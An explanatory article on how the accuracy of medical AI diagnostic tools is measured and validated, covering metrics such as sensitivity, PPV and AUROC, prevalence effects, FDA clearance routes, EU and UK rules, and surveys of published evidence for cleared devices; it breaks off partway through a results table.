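# How medical AI diagnostic tools are validated, and why their claimed accuracy is hard to verify

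## What these tools do and how their accuracy is measured

Medical AI diagnostic tools are computer programs that use information about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or health records, to produce a finding, a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis. Most recent tools use machine learning. Developers fit a model to many past cases with known diagnoses, and the model then produces outputs for new patients. A company needs a regulator's permission to sell such software as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices in the United States, and products sold in the European Union must carry the CE mark. Makers commonly state how accurate their tools are. Validation means checking whether the stated figure is right, which patients it holds for, and whether a tool that reaches it improves patients' care.

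### Types of tool

The most familiar use of these tools is detecting possible abnormalities in medical images. GI Genius processes the live video from a colonoscopy, draws a green square around any patch of bowel that may be a polyp, and plays a short sound. It does not make a diagnosis; the clinician decides whether the marked spot is a lesion and what to do about it, as the FDA explained when it authorised the device in 2021. Newer products detect more kinds of abnormality at once. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software that marks lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. Its developers built it from a foundation model, a large general model that can be adapted to narrower tasks.

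Triage software changes which cases clinicians review first and how quickly. Viz.AI Contact analyses brain CT images and, if it detects a suspected blockage in a large vessel, sends a text message to a stroke specialist while the first-line clinician is still doing the standard review. The FDA permitted its sale on the understanding that nobody would rely on it alone to make or confirm a diagnosis.

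An autonomous tool gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of the retina in people with diabetes and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year. When a triage tool misses a problem, a clinician can still catch it in the ordinary reading of the scan, but a problem missed by an autonomous tool may go undetected until the next appointment.

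The overview *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes risk scores built to predict deterioration, complications, hospitalisation and death from health records, laboratory results and physiological signals. It also reports that machine learning has not consistently outperformed well-specified conventional statistics at these predictions. One widely used American score estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

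Generative systems, the newest group, produce text and can name a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* had such models choose among four categories of blistering mouth disease and counted how often the model's main diagnosis matched the one established by clinical and tissue examination. There is no settled way to test these systems for approval. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency assessment" that would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use and is loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify.

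### The measures

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing the tool's output with a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert judgement that investigators treat as the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the comparison yields four counts. True positives (TP) are sick people the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are sick people it misses. True negatives (TN) are healthy people it does not flag, and false positives (FP) are healthy people it flags.

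*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as a worked example. Before surgery, this model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which can help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women.

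| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 414 ÷ 434 = 95.4% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 296 ÷ 460 = 64.3% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 414 ÷ 578 = 71.6% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 296 ÷ 316 = 93.7% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 710 ÷ 894 = 79.4% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of people with and without the disease, respectively, whom the tool classifies correctly. Positive and negative predictive value (PPV and NPV) are the shares of the tool's positive and negative results that are correct. Predictive values fit the situation of a doctor with a flagged patient, who knows the tool's output but not whether the patient has the disease.

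All five figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient. Lowering it catches more people who have the disease but also flags more who don't. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the ADNEX case, a 10% threshold means that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. At 5% they would accept up to 19, and at 40% only three for every two operations on women with cancer. Developers often instead pick the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the Youden index). Van Calster and colleagues reject that practice because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, as do Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists.

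The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does away with the threshold. Pair every sick person with every well person; the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the sick one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the sick person scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number sick × number well)

The 434 women with cancer and 460 without form 199,640 pairs of one woman from each group. ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher estimate in about 91% of these pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.91. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

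A tool is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the condition. The crudest check divides the number of cases observed by the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. ADNEX predicted about 353 cancers and there were 434, a ratio of 1.23, so the model underestimated risk in these women. A calibration plot compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range.

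Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities using the outcomes of the same 894 women. This improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%. More women were now above the threshold, so sensitivity rose to 98.4% and specificity dropped to 41.5%. Accuracy fell despite the better calibration because a missed cancer and a needless operation each count as one error.

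Net benefit puts the costs back in. With N patients and threshold t, it is

Net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a 10% risk threshold, each false positive subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443 before the correction and 0.444 after it, compared with 0.428 for performing extensive surgery on all 894 women. This advantage is real but small, equivalent to treating about 14 more cancers properly per thousand women with no added needless surgery. The AUROC of 0.91 does not show the size of this advantage.

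### Why "95% accurate" means little

A diagnostic tool can have high accuracy and still miss most people who have the disease. The review *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* lists a type 2 diabetes model by Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano with 85% accuracy, 98% specificity and 11.6% sensitivity, which means it missed almost nine in ten people with diabetes. These figures imply that about 15% of the test group had diabetes, so a program that never flagged anyone would also have been about 85% accurate.

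Quoting sensitivity and specificity together avoids this trap, but it does not tell a doctor how far to trust a flag. That depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the condition, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 10,000 people in two settings.

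| | Half are sick | 1% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Well people flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| PPV | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% | 90 ÷ 1,080 = 8.3% |
| NPV | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% | 8,910 ÷ 8,920 = 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The software and its accuracy are the same in both settings, but in the second, eleven of every twelve flags are false because there are so many more well people. The 50% column is close to what companies use in studies they submit for regulatory approval. According to Klontzas and colleagues, disease prevalence in those studies is commonly around half, mainly because this keeps them to a manageable size.

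One example is a product with FDA clearance and the CE mark that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, on scans taken for other reasons. It has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 3% of patients have a clot, 1,000 scans would produce about 28 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only 37% of flags would be correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The tool's accuracy would still be 95%, which is lower than the 97% it would get by flagging nobody.

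Klontzas and colleagues conclude that such a tool is not advisable at that prevalence, and fear it would lead to extra scans and needless blood thinners. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that conclusion, because whether a PPV is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the tool flags wrongly. Fewer than two false alarms per clot is far better than the nine to one that gynaecological surgeons accept for an operation. If a false alarm leads only to a second look at the scan, many hospitals might gladly accept the tool. False alarms do more harm if radiologists tend to go along with the flag, as the same guide warns.

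The experts also disagree about which summary figure suits rare conditions. Klontzas and colleagues hold that the AUROC can look misleadingly high there, and prefer measures such as the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

The clot detector's F1 score is 53%. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider the AUROC misleading, since it was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. But of the 32 measures they assessed, F1 is the only one that fails both of their tests of soundness. They object mainly that it leaves out true negatives, the people whom the tool correctly spares further treatment. Someone deciding whether to buy a tool can instead use the two figures that F1 combines, the sensitivity and the PPV, with the PPV calculated at the hospital's own prevalence.

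A tool's measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard it is compared with. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines this as the best available method of establishing who has the condition, and requires that it not use the new test's result. The best available method varies widely. For GI Genius it was laboratory examination of the tissue. For Viz.AI Contact it was the reading of two neuroradiologists, so a blockage that the software caught and both of them missed would count as a false positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* included some studies that used a clinician's reading of the heart tracing as the standard and others that used an invasive examination of the arteries. In the first group, a sensitivity of 90% measures how well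 the software matches the clinician, whereas in the second it measures how well the software detects the disease. Where no adequate standard exists, the FDA wants companies to report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients a study includes. The Bayes' rule calculation above holds both fixed while prevalence changes, but in practice they shift too. A study that compares the severely ill with the perfectly healthy leaves out the doubtful cases, and the FDA warns that its results will be too optimistic. Readers cannot always check published accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many of the studies it reviewed had not reported enough figures to rebuild the four counts.

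### Small test sets and confidence intervals

Even a fair study can only estimate a tool's sensitivity, because it tests a sample of patients and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. Investigators express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

The FDA guidance works through a test on 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition and 169 do not. The tool flags 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the 169, a specificity of 99.4%. For a proportion p observed in n people, the limits of the interval that the agency uses are

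[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The specificity estimate is based on 169 well people, and its interval runs from 96.7% to 99.9%. The sensitivity estimate is based on only 51 sick people, so its interval is wider, from 74.3% to 93.2%. A company could therefore advertise the tool as 86% sensitive when it actually misses a quarter of the sick. With ten times as many sick people and the same measured sensitivity, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 89%.

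Even this narrow interval for specificity leaves the PPV very uncertain when the disease is rare. In a population where 1% are sick, if sensitivity stays at 86.3%, the PPV is 21% at the bottom of the specificity interval and 89% at the top. A test on 220 people is too small to show whether most of the tool's flags in that population would be correct.

Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of its two groups, usually the sick. At a prevalence of 1%, finding even 51 sick people takes about 5,100 patients, which makes enriched test sets, to which investigators deliberately add sick cases, appealing. Adding patients narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't fix a poor reference standard or an unrepresentative sample, and the interval doesn't reflect either problem.

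### Accuracy, clinical usefulness and patient outcomes

A tool that classifies correctly may not help the clinician who uses it, and even if it does, patients may be no healthier. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for doctors reading AI studies, puts the question of what decision the tool changes ahead of all others. Different kinds of study address a tool's accuracy, its usefulness to clinicians and its effect on patients' health.

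| Kind of study | What investigators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study | They run the tool on data that existed before they planned the study. | Does it classify correctly? |
| External validation | They test it on patients from a place or source that played no part in building it. | Does it classify correctly elsewhere? |
| Silent deployment | They run it on live patients and hide the output from clinicians. | Does it classify correctly in today's practice? |
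| Reader study | Clinicians judge the same cases with and without it. | Does it help clinicians, in an experiment? |
| Prospective study | They fix the plan first, then enrol patients or collect data. | Any of the three, depending on what they measure |
| Randomized trial | They assign patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without it. | Does it help clinicians or, if the trial tracks health, patients? |
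| Monitoring after sale | Hospitals or makers keep checking its output against later diagnoses. | Does it still classify correctly? |

The company behind Viz.AI Contact submitted a retrospective study of 300 CT images to show how well the software classified them, and real-world evidence that it could help clinicians by alerting a specialist sooner. Earlier treatment may well limit the damage from a stroke, but neither piece of evidence, as the FDA described it, measured how patients recovered.

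Colonoscopy software has been tested more thoroughly than most of these tools. For its decision on GI Genius, the FDA relied on a randomized trial in Italy whose main analysis covered 263 people. Doctors using the tool found at least one confirmed adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 55.1% of patients, compared with 42.0% without it. The difference is 13 percentage points, but with so few patients, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 25 points. A 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 participants, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, also found a benefit, with a 20% relative rise in the adenoma detection rate and 55% fewer missed adenomas.

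Those results show whether the software helps doctors find growths, but not whether the additional growths would have done any harm. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 1,356 people in Taiwan at centres where doctors already found adenomas at a high rate. Detection with the software was no worse than without it. It rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup, people whose stool test had shown blood, where the gain came from very small adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up.

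The available figure for cancer itself comes from a simulation. Thiruvengadam and colleagues, whose 2023 model appears in the review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, estimated 79 fewer colorectal cancers and 34 fewer deaths over a lifetime for every 10,000 people. They assumed that the software raises detection for every doctor who uses it, which did not happen in the Taiwanese trial.

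## What device regulators require before a tool is sold

Device law allows different kinds of evidence. The FDA considered a randomized trial when it authorised GI Genius, while the accuracy evidence for Viz.AI Contact was a retrospective study of 300 scans. The evidence a maker must provide depends first on whether the law treats its software as a medical device. If it does, the requirements depend on how much harm an error could do and, in the United States, on whether a similar product is already on the market.

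### Which software counts as a device in the United States

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Congress exempted some CDS from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the table. The table's examples come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on how the agency reads the law.

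| The software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or monitor | It uses the radiologist's written report | It looks for abnormalities on the scan itself |
| Display or analyse medical information, about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines | It uses a single blood glucose result from the record | It uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
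| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | It lists diagnostic tests to consider, in order of priority | It gives a specific diagnosis |
| Let the professional review the basis for the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | It explains its inputs and reasoning, and the decision can wait | It sounds an alarm for a life-threatening condition |

One exempt product in the guidance is for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The software takes a patient's age and average daily step count and lists follow-up options for the clinician, such as an office visit, a chest CT or a breathing test. It also shows how it uses the step count, compares the patient with similar people and flags days with missing data. The decision isn't urgent, so the clinician has time to check the reasoning.

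Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and alerts staff is a device, even if it analyses no image or signal, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent alert.

Software can count as a device no matter how much testing is behind it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company trains software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its use is not urgent and its output is a list, but it is still a device, partly because the company does not adequately disclose which information from the patient's record the software uses.

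A company can sell exempt software without showing the FDA any evidence. The agency recommends that the company describe its data and validation studies in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. But no reviewer checks that description before sale, and a hospital that doubts the stated accuracy has to test the software itself. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers still counts as a device.

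### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published this guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29. Commissioner Marty Makary said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device because it did not offer the clinician a list of options. Covington, a law firm, points out that this seemed to oblige developers to supply a list even where only one option made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements in that situation, a policy called enforcement discretion, as long as the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Another is software that analyzes symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and may name a single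 diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

The FDA also deleted a statement that risk scores fail the criterion on recommendations, and it now lists several scores that do not need authorisation. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would need authorisation if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

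This policy is weaker than an exemption. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device" clinical decision support. However, in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) said that these products fail the criterion on recommendations and that the agency is choosing not to enforce the rules. The FDA can therefore start enforcing them if it sees the need, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

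Software that analyses images or signals is still a device, as is software for urgent decisions. The FDA treats the latter as a device because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, which it believes grows when people have little time. Cooley calls this controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA cites only a single 2004 paper on aerospace. The claim could still be true despite the old citation, and reader studies can test it directly.

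Covington notes that the FDA's new guidance does not explain how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", or when a decision becomes time-critical. A score for the next 24 hours needs authorisation and a score for the unspecified "future" does not, so a company with a one-week score cannot easily tell whether it needs authorisation. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one possible method, and does not address chatbots for clinicians.

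The single-diagnosis example matters most for verifying accuracy. The developer has to decide in advance when other diagnoses are unlikely enough to leave out. That decision is sound only if the software is accurate, but the company can sell the software without showing the FDA a test of it.

### The three routes to the US market

A company normally needs the FDA's permission before selling software that counts as a device, if the agency enforces its rules for that software. The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. Nearly all AI diagnostic tools are in class II, the middle one.

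| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Usual evidence for a diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the predicate, is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | Software testing and an accuracy test, often on stored cases; sometimes a reader study |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind and of low to moderate risk | It is safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets for the new type | An accuracy study, sometimes prospective, and sometimes evidence from clinical use |
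| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, the highest risk | It is safe and effective on its own evidence | Clinical studies, usually prospective |

Almost all AI devices go through the 510(k) route. Of the 691 that the FDA had listed up to 2023, 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had gone through De Novo and three had premarket approval, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

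To be substantially equivalent in the legal sense, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, but the differences must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the choice of predicate determines the product's classification, the special controls (requirements specific to that type of device) and the information that the company must supply on safety and effectiveness.

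GI Genius, Viz.AI Contact and IDx-DR all came to market through De Novo, because nothing like them was on sale. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, describes this route as cumbersome, expensive and slow compared with a 510(k). It also helps competitors, because the FDA creates a new device type when it grants a De Novo request, and later companies can use the first product as a predicate. Viz.AI Contact's De Novo request created the category of radiological triage and notification software.

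### One device's public summary

BriefCase-Triage, from the Israeli company Aidoc, belongs to that category. In February 2025 the FDA cleared a version that looks for pulmonary embolism on scans taken for other reasons, the same task as the clot detector in the earlier prevalence example. For each such clearance, the FDA publishes a summary that the company writes.

BriefCase-Triage has a narrow intended use. It analyses contrast-enhanced scans that include the lungs, while radiologists read them as usual. If it detects a possible clot, it sends a notification with a low-quality preview labelled as unsuitable for diagnosis. It never removes a scan from the queue or moves one down. Aidoc therefore had to show that the alerts were accurate and fast, but not that anyone could diagnose a clot from them.

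The predicate was Aidoc's own earlier version, which accepted only chest CT scans from single-energy machines, in slices up to 3 mm thick. The new version also accepts dual-energy scans, slices up to 5 mm thick, and other contrast-enhanced images that include the lungs.

Aidoc tested the new version on 498 stored scans from six US sites, using the judgement of three senior radiologists as the reference standard. By that standard, 241 scans showed a clot and 257 did not. The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. If so, the study was not a full external validation.

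| | Performance goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 94.9% |
| Specificity | 80% | 91.4% | 87.3% to 94.6% |

The software comfortably passed. In the test, it flagged 221 of the 241 scans with a clot and 22 of the 257 without one, so about 91% of its flags were correct. Yet the summary gives a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 22.2%. By Bayes' rule, that figure implies a prevalence of about 2.6%, compared with 48% in the test set. At the lower rate, 1,000 scans would include 26 with a clot. The software would flag 24 of them, along with 83 scans that had none.

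Aidoc deserves credit for publishing the less flattering number. The 80% goal is also undemanding. At the same prevalence, a tool with exactly 80% sensitivity and specificity would produce about 21 correct flags and 195 false ones, a PPV of roughly 10%.

The summary also lists four alternative thresholds. The strictest has 87.1% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. Compared with the default, it would miss about one more clot per 1,000 scans and raise about 45 fewer false alarms. A hospital could reasonably prefer either setting, so anyone quoting the product's accuracy needs to know which one the hospital uses.

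Aidoc compared the speed of its new version with that of the predicate, the old version. The new version took an average of 40 seconds to send a notification, and the predicate took 282 seconds. These times cover only the wait for the alert, and a radiologist may open the scan much later. The study did not measure how soon patients received treatment or whether they recovered.

### How a chain of predicates carries evidence forward

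In November 2025 Aidoc obtained clearance for another BriefCase-Triage product, which looks for free gas in the abdomen, a possible sign of a perforated bowel. The predicate was again the company's own earlier version. The study design was almost identical to the one for the previous condition. Aidoc used 394 stored scans from six US sites, three radiologists and an 80% goal, and measured a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.6% (FDA, 2025).

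Such chains are normal. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that received 510(k) clearance in 2024. They relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 137 had themselves come through the 510(k) route and four had gone through De Novo. Fifty of the 141 did not use machine learning, so some companies had shown that an AI product was equivalent to conventional technology.

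Critics object that comparing a new device with an older one, its predicate, doesn't establish that either is effective. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, argues that equivalence shows only that a product adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so if the predicate was ineffective, the new device may be too. Small differences can also add up over several clearances until the latest device has little in common with the first. Pai adds that long chains of predicates make it difficult to reconstruct why the FDA considered a device equivalent.

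This criticism applies only partly to imaging AI. Aidoc ran a new accuracy test for each of its two clearances, so the sensitivity figure for its 2025 clot detector does not come from an old study of a different program. But the accepted standard of proof does carry over from one product to the next. If the FDA clears one triage product based on a few hundred stored scans, the next company can plan a similar study and expect it to be enough. The process does not require anyone to find out whether the alerts help patients, so many products of the same type can be cleared without evidence that they do.

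### Planned changes and unfinished guidance

The abdominal gas detector differed from its predicate mostly in its training and performance, but Aidoc still filed a new 510(k). A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid such repeat filings. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what result counts as a pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later release those changes without a new marketing submission, as Fox reported in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*. The changes must stay within the plan and the device's intended use.

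The FDA's guidance on these plans is dated December 4, 2024, and the agency issued an updated version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The plans let companies correct weaknesses sooner, but they make published accuracy figures harder to interpret. After an update, a hospital may be running a newer version than the one in the public summary, and the FDA will have reviewed the test method but not the new result. A company that tests every update on the same stored cases can also end up tuning its software to those cases.

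The FDA's clearance database now records whether a product has such a plan, so buyers can check. The entry for another BriefCase-Triage product, which the FDA cleared in January 2026, shows that the agency did not authorise a plan for it.

Broader guidance on AI devices remains unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what companies should put in their applications. It also covers the design, deployment and maintenance of AI devices, since the FDA wants makers to manage risks over a product's whole life. The draft was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that finalising it had become a top priority for the following twelve months. Until it is final, the draft is labelled "not for implementation",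 and companies can treat it only as a sign of what the FDA may come to expect.

On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, guidance it had adopted in 2017 from an international forum of regulators (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026). The guidance divided the evidence for medical software into three questions: whether the output is associated with the condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether its results hold up in the intended patients.

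The withdrawal seems to have had little practical effect. According to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness* (2026), the FDA gave no reason for it, and the document had never changed what companies must submit. When the FDA reissued its decision-support guidance three weeks later, it still referred readers to the international forum's version. But US developers have lost an official outline of what a complete clinical case for software includes.

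### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, on a scale of I, IIa, IIb and III. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor can therefore be exempt in the United States, if it shows the basis for its ranking, while official EU guidance lists it as an example of class IIa.

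A device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body before its maker can apply the CE mark. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker chooses the body and pays its fees. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of whether the evidence supports the device's safety, performance and claimed benefits. For software, the trade guide *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026) divides this evaluation into clinical association, analytical validation and clinical performance, much as the withdrawn FDA guidance did.

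Under Article 61 of the Regulation, the maker specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence its device needs, and the notified body judges that justification. New clinical investigations are generally required only for implants and class III devices. A maker of class IIa or IIb software can often use existing data, so a CE mark, like a 510(k) clearance, may be based on a retrospective study. Outsiders usually have less chance of checking the study behind a CE mark, because the Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

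Software can carry the CE mark without having been examined by a notified body. The directives that preceded the Regulation let makers certify much software themselves. Under transitional rules, some of those older products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions and do not significantly change the design or purpose.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, which include any AI medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Makers must, among other things, use suitable and sufficiently representative data, arrange for human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices. They may never apply in full, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the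 device rules that would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly.

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the old EU directives. They leave much diagnostic software in class I, where makers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also accepts CE-marked devices for a transitional period and has proposed to do so indefinitely. It plans to move higher-risk software into classes that need independent assessment, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA and MHRA officials met at a conference in Boston in October 2026 and discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

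### The dispute over how strict the rules should be

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. It concedes that rules can be too lax as well as too strict. Others object on legal grounds. According to Covington, critics of the FDA's 2022 decision-support guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that are not in the law.

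The radiology AI company Harrison.ai has petitioned the FDA to let companies that already have a 510(k) clearance for radiology AI add new capabilities without filing again, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The companies would have to meet requirements for studies after sale. The petition covers four types of device, including software that helps diagnose suspected cancer and triage software such as BriefCase-Triage.

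There is a good case for this exchange, because a study of several thousand patients in ordinary care would reveal more than another test on 400 stored scans, half of them chosen because they show the disease. But hospitals would be using the new function before anyone outside the company had seen evidence that it worked. Clearance for detecting one condition is also weak evidence of how well the same company's software detects another. The proposal would improve the evidence only if companies finished the studies promptly and published them, and if the FDA acted on poor results.

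Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, also worry about the looser rules. They agree that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software. But they ask whether the agency has now put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

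Lighter rules can also leave the public with less evidence. Aidoc's summary is short, and the study behind it leaves many questions unanswered, but the summary contains enough information to work out how many alerts would be false. A company does not have to file such a summary if its software is exempt or covered by enforcement discretion, so a hospital may have no official document to compare with the accuracy the company advertises.

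Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He argued in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

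A middle course makes sense for such models. A medical center can test a model on its own patients and compare the predictions with what later happens to them, which a company selling to hundreds of hospitals can't easily do. But the center would be judging its own work, so the rules would need to include some outside check. They would also need to cover what happens when a second hospital wants the model, because good results at the first hospital would not show that it works at the second.

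## What public records show about the evidence behind cleared devices

Several research teams have searched trial registers, medical journals and FDA summaries like Aidoc's to see how much evidence the public can find for authorised products. The share of products with evidence ranged from 0.2% to 77% across their surveys, mostly because the teams counted different things.

### Trials linked to cleared devices

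The lowest figures come from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They studied all the AI devices the FDA had authorised up to December 5, 2025. By September 2026 there were about 1,600, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The team used a program to search the FDA's summary pages for identifiers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials. They then read the register entries and looked for journal papers that cited the same identifiers.

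| What the team found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial whose main measure was a patient outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

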